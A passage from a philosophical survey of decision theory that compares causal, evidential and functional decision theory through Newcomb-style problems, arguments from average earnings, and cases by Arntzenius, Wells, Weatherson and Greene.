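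The argument's appeal to good news is also a problem, because it seems to favour EDT, which ranks acts by how good they would be as news. In the smoking lesion problem, a parent would be glad to hear that her daughter had never wanted to smoke, since this would be evidence that the daughter lacks the lesion. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't conclude that the daughter should refrain from smoking. So by their own standards, a trait can be good news without making the acts it leads to rational.

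The argument improves if we ask what a parent should *teach* her daughter. Teaching has effects, so a causal decision theorist can assess it. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar case, in which someone offers a CDT agent two binding commitments. She accepts a commitment to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which takes effect before the predictor predicts her choice, because it raises her chance of finding the million from 1% to 99%. She declines a commitment not to smoke, which would take effect before the cancer spreads, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking, which she values at $1,000, and her chance of cancer would stay the same.

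A CDT parent would therefore teach her daughter to take one box and not to worry about smoking, which is what FDT recommends in the two problems. This supports the daughter argument better than the appeal to good news does, because the parent reaches FDT's answers without accepting FDT. But it supports only the premise about what to teach.

### Global causal decision theory

MacAskill thinks causal decision theorists can accept much of what attracts people to FDT. He defines "global expected utility theory" as the view that, whatever kind of thing we evaluate, the right one is the one that maximises expected utility. Global CDT applies this with the causal reading of "if", so it assesses acts, characters, rules and procedures each by its own effects.

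MacAskill's example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. MacAskill says that on global CDT, defecting is the right act, assuming that the other player would use the money badly, but a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. The claim about character holds for someone who will face such dilemmas repeatedly, whose past behaviour affects her later opportunities, and whose character other people can read. He thinks we can treat blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker the same way.

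Some writers call this "rational irrationality", but MacAskill rejects the label because it suggests that one thing is both rational and irrational. He says that cooperating is irrational and the disposition it comes from is rational, which is consistent because the two verdicts are about different things.

Greaves (2020) defends the moral version of this view in *Global consequentialism*. She argues that we should use consequences to assess every kind of thing that we can properly call right or wrong, which may include decision procedures, character traits and public moral codes. She thinks that most actual consequentialists have been sympathetic to something like this, and responds to the objection that it is inconsistent. Ord's doctoral thesis, *Beyond action*, which MacAskill cites for his distinctions, also extends consequentialism to motivation and character.

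Even if the verdicts are consistent, nobody can follow both when the right trait reliably produces the wrong act. Someone who has become a cooperator will cooperate, and global CDT implies that she should have defected. The blog post *Ord on Global Consequentialism* (2009) raises a related doubt about whether the global view adds anything. Any consequentialist can already say which traits or rules have the best effects. Some philosophers, including Kagan and Parfit, call only acts "right" and use words like "best" for other things, such as climates. If MacAskill means only that cooperativeness is the best trait to have, Rachel had already said as much about refusing the $1,000. If he means that we have most reason to be cooperative, he needs to explain how this reason bears on someone who is about to choose. The act he calls right is still the one that CDT recommends.

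MacAskill also claims that global CDT can get us "everything we want", which seems too strong. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a perfect psychological twin, in separate rooms:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

FDT recommends that the agent cooperate, because her twin's reasoning will reach the same conclusion as hers. Suppose that the twins will meet only once and that neither can learn anything about the other's character beforehand. Making herself cooperative would not cause her twin to become cooperative, so on the causal reading the trait costs her $1,000 whatever the twin does, and global CDT recommends being a defector. But if one mother had raised both twins to cooperate, she would have caused each to get a million dollars instead of a thousand,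 and global CDT would favor that upbringing. Global CDT's evaluation of a trait therefore depends on who chooses it and for how many people.

### Whether ranking procedures avoids the circularity

To say that one trait is better than another, we must say what each would bring about, and that "would" has the same three readings as before. The table shows how much an agent gains or loses by having the trait on the left. It uses the usual figures, and assumes that Newcomb's predictor models her reasoning and foresees any change in it.

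| Trait | Causal reading | Evidential reading | Functional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, acquired before the prediction | gains $979,000 | gains $979,000 | gains $979,000 |
| One-boxing, acquired after the prediction | loses $1,000 | gains $979,000 | gains $979,000 |
| Cooperating with a twin, acquired by one twin alone | loses $1,000 | gains $999,000 | gains $999,000 |
| Refraining from smoking, despite a possible lesion | loses $1,000 | gains, if the trait is good evidence against the lesion | loses $1,000 |

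Ranking traits therefore removes the disagreement only in some cases. As with Rachel's change of mind, a causal decision theorist credits the trait with the million only if the agent acquires it before the prediction. The theorist gives the trait no such credit when only one of the twins acquires it.

The smoking row shows that evidential decision theorists can disagree with the other two even about traits. In the June 2026 essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog uses this case against FDT, arguing that when smoking is correlated with illness, EDT's followers end up better off on average because they smoke less and so tend to be healthier.

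This doesn't follow. Suppose that half of each theory's followers have the lesion. It gives cancer to 99% of those who have it, and 1% of other people get cancer anyway, so half of each group gets cancer. EDT's followers all refrain from smoking and average $500,000, while FDT's followers all smoke and average $501,000. EDT's followers would be healthier only if people with the lesion were less likely to follow EDT. An evidential decision theorist could still take her own restraint as good news if she believed that people who refrain are less likely to have the lesion. But to compare the groups we need to know how common the lesion is in each, and the story doesn't specify this.

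FDT also may not recommend the best procedure for the agent who is choosing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended not having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz concludes that FDT agents have much worse lives than CDT agents in this situation.

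On the causal reading, someone choosing a procedure for this man alone would pick one that tells him not to have children, since he has already been born. Under FDT, we consider what would follow if the recommendation were different for everyone who uses the theory, including his father. A defender of FDT might point out that if the father had also followed CDT, the son would not exist to enjoy the better life. We then have to decide whether to hold the father's choice fixed while we vary the son's, which is the same dispute about counterfactuals.

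### Whether the choice of procedure is the question that matters

Defenders of FDT can reply that the practical question is which procedure to build or adopt. People train themselves, raise children and write software, and for all of this they need to know which ways of deciding work well. Yudkowsky and Soares think the question is especially important for AI systems, because programs are easier to copy than brains and often easier to predict. A programmer can reasonably want to know how a program will fare, whatever philosophers say about its individual acts.

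The two sides might agree about which machine to build. A causal decision theorist who expects her machine to meet Newcomb's predictor will build it to one-box, provided that the prediction comes after she builds it, just as the AI in Yudkowsky's 2008 example rewrites its own code to one-box.

Schwarz agrees that it makes sense to ask which decision rule an engineer should choose to get an agent the most utility over its lifetime, but he thinks the answer depends on the agent's environment. He adds that the engineer could keep the rule and change what the agent wants instead. Suppose two arrested twins each get one year in prison if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. A selfish CDT agent confesses. But suppose she cares about her twin's sentence as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, her silence brings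 their total to two years and her confession brings it to ten. If her twin confesses, the total is ten years either way. Silence is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a CDT agent can choose it. Similarly, a man with enough pride would rather let a blackmailer expose him than pay her, so a blackmailer who could predict this would leave him alone.

Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares about other people. Such an agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never come up. His proposal makes it harder to credit a decision theory for an agent's success, since the agent's values may be responsible. It also leaves open which values to use when scoring the outcome. If the blackmailer exposes the proud man anyway, he may consider that better than paying, but before he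 became proud he would have called it a disaster.

In *Not Even Wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog makes the more basic objection that decision theories are about which choices are rational, and that the engineer's question of how to program an AI is a separate matter. In one of the essay's examples, everyone is in a deep sleep, and a predictor with 99.9% accuracy wakes you only if he expects you to cut off your own leg, painfully and for no benefit, thirty years after waking. Waking is very good for you, so you are better off being disposed to cut off your leg. But when the thirty years are up, you are already awake, and FDT still recommends cutting it off, which Bentham's Bulldog calls crazy.

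The essay adds that the argument from utility simply assumes that the beneficial dispositions are also the rational ones. Other theories distinguish the two, so FDT's defenders need to justify equating them.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act in advance, it is also rational to behave predictably as though one had. Like Demski, they expect the correct decision theory to endorse its own use. CDT instead advises its followers to abandon it for future problems of this kind. Some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and Joyce, accept that CDT has this consequence and say that such inconsistency over time is rational.

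The disagreement is about whether a reason to bind oneself is also a reason to act the same way later without having been bound. A CDT agent will say that it isn't, because binding herself causes the prediction and the later act does not. Yudkowsky and Soares think a theory that separates these reasons is unfit to tell us what is rational. Calling the choice of procedure a "different question" doesn't refute them, since they argue that the answer to one question should settle the other.

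### The exchange of 2026

Bentham's Bulldog also complains that FDT has no real content, because nobody has said when two processes run the same algorithm, and quotes MacAskill's example of two calculators, one of which shows a minus sign exactly where the other doesn't. The calculators are running different algorithms if the sign means "negative" on both, but the same algorithm if its meaning is reversed on one of them. MacAskill thinks there is no further fact about which it is.

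Within a week, a defender of FDT answered with a "pragmatic" version that avoids having to define sameness. The agent first works out what CDT recommends and how much she expects to get from it. She then looks for processes that match her own decision-making once she relabels their inputs and outputs, as the two calculators match once we relabel the signs. Her evidence for a match could come from shared computer code, for example, or from testing whether the two ever diverge. For each likely match, she works out which policy would do best if the other process followed it too, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She adopts the best of these policies if it beats CDT's recommendation, and otherwise follows CDT.

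For example, suppose an agent thinks there is a probability *p* that Newcomb's predictor perfectly simulated her, and is sure that the opaque box is empty if he didn't. She values one-boxing at *p* × $1,000,000 and her fallback, taking both boxes, at $1,000, so she takes one box if *p* is more than 0.1%. If the predictor only looked for a gene that correlates with two-boxing, she finds no process that matches her reasoning and takes both boxes.

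This helps answer the complaint that FDT says nothing, because it specifies what evidence the agent should look for. But it doesn't make the comparison with CDT neutral, because the calculation still treats her present choice as settling what the simulation did, even though the simulation has already run. A CDT agent could be certain that the simulation was perfect and still take both boxes. The proposal concedes that FDT's critics judge the choice in the situation that has arisen, while its defenders judge the whole policy, and that the word "rational" doesn't settle which is right.

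A proposal to read FDT as a theory of commitment followed a few days later. In one case, a blackmailer will threaten you only if he predicts that you will pay him $100. All sides agree that you should bind yourself to refuse if you can do so before he makes his prediction. The proposal is to make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have bound yourself to do. Someone who has made this commitment refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver who rescued her from the desert. She follows FDT's recommendations without needing to believe that she can change the past, and she can admit that the later act is irrational.

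This is close to global CDT, except that it replaces separate assessments of many traits with a single commitment. To apply it, we still need to know what each commitment would have brought about, and the proposal doesn't settle the dispute between causal and evidential theorists over such questions. A commitment made today also can't cause a prediction made yesterday. The reply is that almost nobody has yet predicted us closely enough for this to matter. That seems right about human beings, but it wouldn't help Rachel if the psychologist had already studied her.

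People may also be unable to bind themselves by an act of will. If the rescued traveller can still walk away from the cash machine, then under CDT she should. If she can't, she no longer has a choice to evaluate. The commitment reading therefore explains why someone might want to become the kind of person who pays, but accepting it means giving up Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that paying is itself the rational act.

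## Counting what people actually receive

The simplest way to keep disputed counterfactuals out of a score is to count the money people actually receive. Suppose that 1,000 people take one box and 1,000 take both, and that the predictor is right about 99% of each group. The one-boxers leave with $990,000 on average and the two-boxers with $11,000. Defenders of CDT, EDT and FDT will all get these figures, because the calculation doesn't depend on what anyone would have received by choosing differently.

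Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, calls this score the actual average value of an act:

Av(*a*) = Σ rf(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, and rf(*o* | *a*) is the proportion of those choosing *a* who ended up with *o*. The formula is EDT's expected utility with observed frequencies in place of the agent's probabilities.

This resemblance makes it hard to turn the score into advice without taking a side. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*, starts from the worry that we can't test decision theories because we can't test counterfactuals. A learner who faces many Newcomb-like problems can still do whatever has brought high rewards in similar problems, and Oesterheld shows that this learner ends up following EDT. Everyone can accept the record of who earned what, but EDT already recommends choosing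 the act with the best record.

### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers have long taunted two-boxers with the averages. Lewis, himself a two-boxer, phrases the taunt as "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" and answers that the predictor reserved the riches for the irrational. He then asks whether one-boxers must accept this answer too. It seems that a good enough predictor could make irrational people rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. If so, nobody should treat the one-boxers' wealth as evidence that they chose well.

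Lewis reports with regret that this argument fails. He imagines that the predictor changes sides and announces that he will now leave the million only for people whose choice is irrational by EDT's standard. Let *p*₁ be the agent's probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *p*₂ her probability that it is there if she takes both. One box is then worth *p*₁ × $1,000,000 to an EDT agent, and two boxes are worth *p*₂ × $1,000,000 + $1,000. EDT therefore favours one box exactly when *p*₁ exceeds *p*₂ by more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

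- EDT condemns taking one box. The predictor then pays one-boxers, so *p*₁ is close to 1 and *p*₂ close to 0, and EDT favours one box after all.
- EDT condemns taking both. The predictor then pays two-boxers, so *p*₁ is close to 0 and *p*₂ close to 1, and EDT favours two boxes after all.
- EDT is indifferent. The predictor then pays nobody, both probabilities are close to 0, and two boxes come out $1,000 ahead, so EDT isn't indifferent.

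The story contradicts itself each time, because announcing a large prize for an act makes that act rational by EDT's standard. Some people suggested to Lewis that an EDT agent could escape by being certain she will do the rational thing and take both boxes, which would leave *p*₁ undefined. He replied that someone still deliberating can't already be certain what she will do.

Unlike a two-boxer, an EDT agent can therefore never expect, as she chooses, that the act she thinks irrational will go with riches. Lewis calls the result a standoff. Two-boxers can consistently say that the one-boxers' wealth proves nothing, and one-boxers can consistently say that it proves a great deal. The philosopher Adam Bales defended this verdict in 2018 against those who think the argument refutes CDT. In his version of the argument, it counts against a theory if its followers foreseeably end up less well off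 than people who decide in some other way. One-boxers succeed by that measure on all three readings of "if", because it compares only what each group receives. Bales nevertheless thinks that the debate over CDT ends in deadlock.

### From earning more to choosing rationally

Ahmed and Price (2012), in *Arntzenius on ‘Why ain’cha rich?’*, state the argument in premises, which makes it easier to find the disputed step. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, repeats their version with small changes of wording. It runs roughly as follows:

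1. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing brings a higher average return than two-boxing.
2. Everyone can see this.
3. So one-boxing foreseeably does better.
4. So CDT commits anyone who faces the problem to the option that is foreseeably worse.

Ahmed and Price conclude that it is rational to take one box. The first two premises involve no counterfactual, but "does better" in the third line is ambiguous. If it means that one-boxers as a group earn more, the line adds nothing to the premises, and a CDT agent can agree. If it means that she would gain by taking one box today, she will reply that she would lose $1,000. The fourth line requires something closer to the second meaning, since it is about which option is worse for an agent who has to choose.

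One could close the gap with the principle that an act is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return. Ian Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, rejects this version as circular, because an act's expected return, in the sense the argument needs, is its value according to EDT. He thinks one-boxers should instead start from the averages and ask what explains them. EDT's followers end up richer than CDT's, and the best explanation is supposed to be that EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't. This version doesn't define rationality in EDT's terms, but its conclusion depends on how good that explanation is.

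### Whom to average over

Wells gives a rival explanation with a case he calls Bluecomb. The boxes hold the usual amounts, but the day before each choice a reliable observer puts the million in the opaque box if she judges that the agent has blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes only the opaque box every month and nearly always gets $1,000,000. Green, who has green eyes, takes both and nearly always gets $1,000. Blue is richer because of eye colour, even though taking one box loses $1,000 a month. Even EDT recommends taking both boxes here, since agents already know their own eye colour and learn nothing more about it from their choice.

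Suppose that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan, and fills the box for people with a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. Wells says this property explains the one-boxers' wealth just as blue eyes explain Blue's. In the dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe makes the same complaint to Erica, who had more money in front of her. Schwarz compares the taunt to advising people to fly first class because everyone who does is rich.

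A one-boxer can answer that the neural property isn't like eye colour, because it goes with the way a person chooses. But then we need a reason to read the averages one way and not the other. We can sort the 2,000 people in the first example by what was in their opaque boxes:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box full | 990 people, $1,000,000 each | 10 people, $1,001,000 each |
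| Opaque box empty | 10 people, $0 each | 990 people, $1,000 each |
| Everyone | $990,000 on average | $11,000 on average |

Two-boxers did better in the first two rows and one-boxers did better in the last. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. All the figures are money people received, so neither ranking relies on a counterfactual. But the rankings conflict, and we can't tell from the figures which to use.

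In ordinary statistics, we usually choose a comparison group by asking what causes what. A hospital that admits the sickest patients may have a higher death rate than its neighbour, even if it does better with both mild and severe cases. A patient choosing between them should compare patients as ill as she is, because her choice of hospital won't change how ill she was when she arrived. A CDT agent reasons the same way about the boxes, so she reads the first two rows. An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about which row she is in, so she reads the last. We left the counterfactual out of the score, but we still have to consider it when we choose the comparison group.

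Arntzenius shows that this choice makes no difference when people's acts don't correlate with their causal circumstances and an agent's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Following CDT then also maximises the actual average value. When acts and circumstances do correlate, as in Newcomb's problem, following CDT may not maximise that average. Arntzenius thinks a rational person may have to accept a lower average in such cases.

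### Arntzenius's baseball bets

Arntzenius also tries to turn the taunt around. Mary, an EDT agent, has to place one of two bets on each of a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the games, and the payoffs are as follows:

| | Yankees win (90%) | Red Sox win (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the Yankees | gains $1 | loses $2 | gains $0.70 |
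| Bet on the Red Sox | loses $1 | gains $2 | loses $0.70 |

Before Mary places each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win. If he says she will win, she expects to gain $1 on the Yankees or $2 on the Red Sox. If he says she will lose, she expects to lose $2 on the Yankees or $1 on the Red Sox. The Red Sox look better either way, so she always backs them. Over 100 games she wins $20 and loses $90. A CDT agent who ignores the announcements and always backs the Yankees wins $90 and loses $20.

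Ahmed and Price make two objections. The first is that the example is "subtly incoherent", and it draws on the philosopher Michael Dummett's discussion of when someone can coherently believe that an act affects the past. Trouble might arise, for instance, if an agent resolves to back the Yankees if the predictor says she will lose, and the Red Sox if he says she will win. If the Yankees are going to win, neither prediction can be true.

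Ahmed and Price also object that Arntzenius averages over the wrong population of acts. As Wells explains it, before the announcement Mary expects bets on the Red Sox to lose money, but EDT doesn't yet advise her to make one. Afterwards, EDT advises her to bet on the Red Sox, but she no longer expects to do worse by following that advice. Among bettors who know they will win, those who back the Red Sox get $2 and those who back the Yankees get $1. Among those who know they will lose, Red Sox backers lose $1 and Yankees backers lose $2. Mary's overall average is poor because she is told much more often that she will lose than that she will win.

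This is the two-boxer's reply with the sides exchanged. In Newcomb's problem, EDT agents receive more on average overall, but the CDT agent wants to compare people with the same amount in the box. CDT agents receive more on average overall in the baseball case, and there it is the EDT agent who wants a narrower comparison, between people who have heard the same announcement.

The EDT agent can reply that Mary has heard the announcement, whereas nobody in Newcomb's problem has seen inside the opaque box. Ahmed accordingly says that an outcome is foreseeable only if the agent can foresee it from her own evidence when she chooses. Schwarz accepts that EDT's followers don't foreseeably do worse in this sense, but asks why we should judge a decision rule by that standard. He thinks Ahmed is evaluating rules by their expected payoff at the time of choice, calculated with conditional probabilities,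 which amounts to asking whether they agree with EDT. A CDT agent can add that she doesn't need to see inside the box, because she knows that taking both boxes would be better whatever she saw.

A further weakness of Arntzenius's example is that the CDT agent's winnings depend on an assumption, made in a footnote, that he has no beliefs about which bet he will place. Wells drops the assumption. If the predictor has said that the bet will lose, CDT favours the Yankees only when the agent thinks they have more than a two-thirds chance of winning. But if he expects to back the Yankees and knows that his bet will lose, he must think that the Yankees will probably lose, so CDT favours the Red Sox. If he expects to back the Red Sox, CDT favours the Yankees by the same reasoning. He therefore can't count on always backing the Yankees, which is how he would average a gain of $0.70. Wells adds that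 if a small fee would silence the predictor for the whole series, both agents would pay it and then back the Yankees, and neither would end up richer than the other.

### A case with equal opportunities

Wells wants an example in which EDT's followers earn less and their circumstances don't explain why. He begins with a case in which a fair coin has determined whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000, and the agent can take the box for free or buy it for $3,000. People who take it for free gain $1,000 on average, and people who buy it lose $2,000. Everyone has the same chance of getting the cheque, so we can attribute the difference to their choices.

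In his main case, Newcomb Coin Toss, the agent faces the same box and the same two options. After the coin lands, a predictor foresees whether she will buy the box and sets a light. If the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free, he turns the light on. If it holds the invoice and he expects her to buy, he turns the light off. Otherwise he tosses another fair coin to decide. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

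Suppose for simplicity that the predictor is always right. The averages for people who look at the light are then:

| | Take the box for free | Buy the box |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | gain $2,667 | gain $3,000 |
| Light off | lose $4,000 | lose $3,667 |
| Everyone who looks | gain $1,000 | lose $2,000 |

For example, someone who sees the light on and buys the box must have the cheque, because the predictor would have turned the light off for a buyer with the invoice. She pays $3,000 and gets $6,000. Someone who sees the light on and takes the box for free has only a two-thirds chance of having the cheque. EDT therefore recommends buying whether the light is on or off, and it still does if the predictor is right 99% of the time.

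Eva, an EDT agent, knows that she will reason this way if she looks. At the start, she values taking the box for free at $1,000 and buying it at −$2,000. So she pays $2,000 to avoid seeing the light, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. Casey, a CDT agent, looks at the light, ignores it and takes the box for free, because paying $3,000 can't change what is inside. She gains $1,000 on average. An FDT agent would do the same, since the predictor's forecast doesn't affect the contents of the box either.

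Eva's case matters because she ends up with less money than Casey, not merely because she pays a fee. Wells also describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look inside the opaque box or pay to choose without looking. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, an EDT agent would pay up to $799,000 not to look, because she would take both boxes if she looked, and the predictor would probably have foreseen that. Paying so much seems strange, but she still ends up richer on average than the CDT agent, so this case gives no argument from earnings against EDT.

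Eva could avoid her loss in Newcomb Coin Toss if she could bind herself at the start to look at the light and then take the box for free. Some philosophers say that odd consequences for people who can't bind themselves shouldn't count against a theory. Wells replies that Casey can't bind herself either and still makes money, so their shared inability doesn't explain the difference in their results.

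Ahmed (2020), in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere*, denies that Wells has presented any decision problem in which EDT's followers do worse than CDT's with the same opportunities. He says Wells's example could describe any of four problems, and that EDT's followers do at least as well as CDT's in all of them. He also offers a case in which CDT's followers have the same opportunities to make money as EDT's but end up worse off. According to Weatherson, part of Ahmed's complaint is that Eva and Casey aren't in the same situation at the start, because Eva expects to follow EDT after seeing the light and Casey expects to follow CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen later, which bears on whether to pay the fee.

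Weatherson doubts that this is fair to Wells, because the agents in the original argument also have different beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent who knows herself believes that the opaque box is empty, while an EDT agent believes that it is full. If such differences invalidate a comparison of earnings, one-boxers lose the argument that Ahmed wants to keep. This seems right to me, but it helps two-boxers only by showing that neither side can use average earnings selectively.

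### Winnings from a branch where both agree

Weatherson's own example avoids the difference in evidence at the point where the theories disagree. Someone tosses a fair coin and shows it to the agent, who announces "Up" or "Down". A demon who hasn't seen the coin then guesses how it landed. He is almost perfect at predicting the agent's strategy, meaning what she will announce after each result. If her strategy gives him no information, or if she surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs, in units of utility, are:

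| | Demon guesses correctly | Demon guesses wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, agent says "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, agent says "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, agent says "Up" | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, agent says "Down" | 44 | 0 |

Every theory recommends saying "Up" after heads. After tails, an EDT agent expects 44 if she says "Down" and an average of 34 if she says "Up", given in each case that the demon foresaw her choice. She therefore says "Down", so her announcements reveal to the demon how the coin landed, and she averages 42 over the whole game.

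Modern versions of CDT disagree about cases where the better act depends on the prediction. Some agree with EDT here, but one developed by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow recommends "Up", because "Up" is better by 12 if the demon predicted "Up", while "Down" is better by only 4 if he predicted "Down". Gallow's agent says "Up" after either result, so the demon learns nothing, and she averages 127.

All of this advantage comes from heads, where both agents say "Up". The EDT agent then gets 40, while Gallow's agent gets an average of 220 because the demon has to guess. After tails, where the two theories disagree, the EDT agent does better by 10. Weatherson points out that if we cut the prize of 400 to anything below 60, EDT has the higher average overall. Changing that prize doesn't affect what either theory recommends after tails. He concludes that we can use the averages to judge which theory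 it would have been best to adopt at the start, whereas EDT and most versions of CDT are about what to do when an agent has to act. He therefore thinks defenders of EDT can't coherently use the argument, though he leaves open whether defenders of theories with a different aim can.

### What counts as the same opportunity

Wells's appeal to equal opportunity is less neutral than it sounds, because he defines opportunity causally. He says we should compare people only if the circumstances in which they choose don't differ systematically. He defines a person's circumstance as a complete account of how the things she cares about depend causally on what she does. This account includes the contents of the opaque box, so one-boxers and two-boxers usually have different opportunities in Newcomb's problem.

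Someone who rejects CDT can group people differently. Ahmed groups them by what they know when they choose, so the two groups face the same problem, since neither has seen inside the box. A defender of FDT can say that everyone had the same opportunity because the predictor applied the same rule to everyone's reasoning. Schwarz concedes that he can't argue for his own causal grouping without begging the question, but he says the same of Ahmed and FDT's defenders. He concludes that these arguments from earnings always beg the question when people use them to decide between theories.

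Ahmed, in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, also challenges the causal line. He calls the claim that poor two-boxers never had a chance of the million the "opportunity defence", and compares it with examples that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced into debates about free will. In a typical Frankfurt case, a man decides for himself to do something, while a hidden observer stands ready to make him do it if he shows signs of deciding otherwise. The observer never has to step in. Advocates of these examples usually say that the man had no opportunity to do anything else. Ahmed argues that anyone who agrees can't also use the opportunity defence. He leaves it to the reader which claim to give up, so a two-boxer can keep her defence by saying that the man did have an opportunity to do something else.

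This dispute affects Newcomb Coin Toss less, because the three readings of "if" agree at the start. The chance of the cheque is 50% whether we suppose that the agent will buy, that someone makes her buy, or that her algorithm outputs "buy". All three readings therefore rank the plans the same way: looking and taking the box for free is worth $1,000, paying the fee and taking it for free is worth −$1,000, and looking and buying is worth −$2,000. This comparison is neutral, and Eva accepts it. Wells notes that if she could make sure of following CDT throughout the problem, EDT would recommend doing so. EDT thus has the same trouble here that CDT has before Newcomb's predictor makes his prediction, since each theory recommends that its followers adopt a way of choosing other than its own.

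The agreement ends when Eva sees the light. Among people who know what she then knows, buyers do better by about $333 whether the light is on or off. She can say the plan of taking the box for free was best at the start and buying is rational now, much as Rachel says it is good to be the type who refuses the $1,000 but irrational to refuse it. Wells thinks the best explanation of Eva's losses is that EDT gives bad advice. I find this explanation more convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, because a coin that nobody's choice could influence decides what is in the box. But an EDT agent who is content to judge each choice by the evidence she has at the time can still reject it.

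### Greene's experiments on theories

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) accepts that earnings don't vindicate EDT, for a reason that also counts against CDT. When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, followers of CDT and EDT take both, and the predictor has usually left the million out. A follower of another theory could therefore ask both groups why they aren't rich. Greene calls a theory "success-first" if its followers do well in worlds that contain both versions of the problem and continue to do well in other cases.

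Greene models the search for such a theory on experimental science. A pharmacist varies the medicine and measures the effect on the disease, while controlling for other influences. A decision theorist can do something similar in thought, with the value of the results as the thing to measure. The outcome depends on what she varies and what she controls:

| What the experimenter varies | What she does about the prediction | Ordinary Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes |
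|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | Holds it fixed, since acts don't cause it | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Acts | Lets it vary where an act is evidence of it | One box | Two boxes |
| Decision theories | Lets the predictor respond to each theory | One box | One box |

The experiments correspond to CDT, EDT and success-first theories. Greene thinks that someone who cares about causes can choose to run the success-first experiment, because using a theory has effects, as an act does. On this view, a causal thinker who takes one box needn't accept EDT's account of expected utility, and she differs from other causal thinkers only in what she chooses to vary.

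Rational choice depends on what an agent believes, but an experiment can only be run in some actual situation. Greene proposes listing all the agent's relevant beliefs, including her probabilities and her views about what causes what, and then imagining a situation in which none of them is mistaken. We can then work out how well each act or theory does on average.

Greene's proposal handles the comparison-group problem better than a simple count of earnings. The philosopher Christopher Meacham, whom Greene cites as a predecessor, suggested that we have some reason to favour a theory if we expect the people who use it to be generally richer. That avoids counterfactuals, but those people might be richer because of some other trait they share, such as blue eyes. An experimenter can remove such differences by assigning theories at random, but she then has to make a causal claim about what each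 theory brings about, which makes the score depend on a counterfactual again. David Gauthier, another predecessor, includes a counterfactual in his definition, which compares an agent's expected utility with what he would get "were he to hold any alternative disposition".

As with the trait of one-boxing, all three readings of "if" agree on this counterfactual when the experimenter assigns the theories before the prediction and the predictor then studies each agent. Agents whose theories require giving up the $1,000 then earn more, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If the experimenter assigns the theories after the prediction, the causal reading gives a different ranking. So Greene's score is neutral only if the agent already had the theory when the predictor studied her.

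We still need a reason to judge a choice by the results of the theory behind it. Greene draws one from the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if a partner in another room named the same side. If both players choose at random, as standard game theory seems to advise, they win half the time. A large majority of people say "heads", so they do much better. Schelling inferred that the best rule anyone can find is a rational rule, whatever its justification.

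The example shows that results can reveal a good rule that theorists had missed. But in that example, following the successful rule is also the best act. According to CDT, EDT and FDT, someone who expects her partner to say "heads" does best by saying "heads" herself. The two differ when the boxes are transparent, because an agent who can see the million gives up $1,000 by following the more successful rule. Arntzenius uses this case against the argument from earnings. He calls people who leave the visible $1,000 "insane" and says that their greater wealth hardly shows that they are more rational. Greene takes the same wealth as a reason to look for a theory on which people should leave the $1,000.

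## Soares and Levinstein's appeal to less disputed cases

Describing the transparent boxes again won't settle the disagreement between Arntzenius and Greene. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) try to avoid such standoffs by arguing for FDT from problems on which they expect people to agree. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on *Functional Decision Theory*, wrote the 2017 paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Benjamin Levinstein is an academic philosopher.

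Levinstein and Soares presented *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020) at a workshop in May 2017, three years before it was published. MacAskill read a revised version before he posted *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* in September 2019. Soares's colleagues announced in MIRI's *November 2019 Newsletter* (2019) that *The Journal of Philosophy* had accepted the paper. Neither the 2017 manuscript nor a longer one prepared for anonymous review mentions MacAskill's note. The argument is a reply to him only in the sense that it meets his charge that FDT's defenders beg the question when they say it does better in the classic cases. It meets that charge by not relying on the most famous of those cases.

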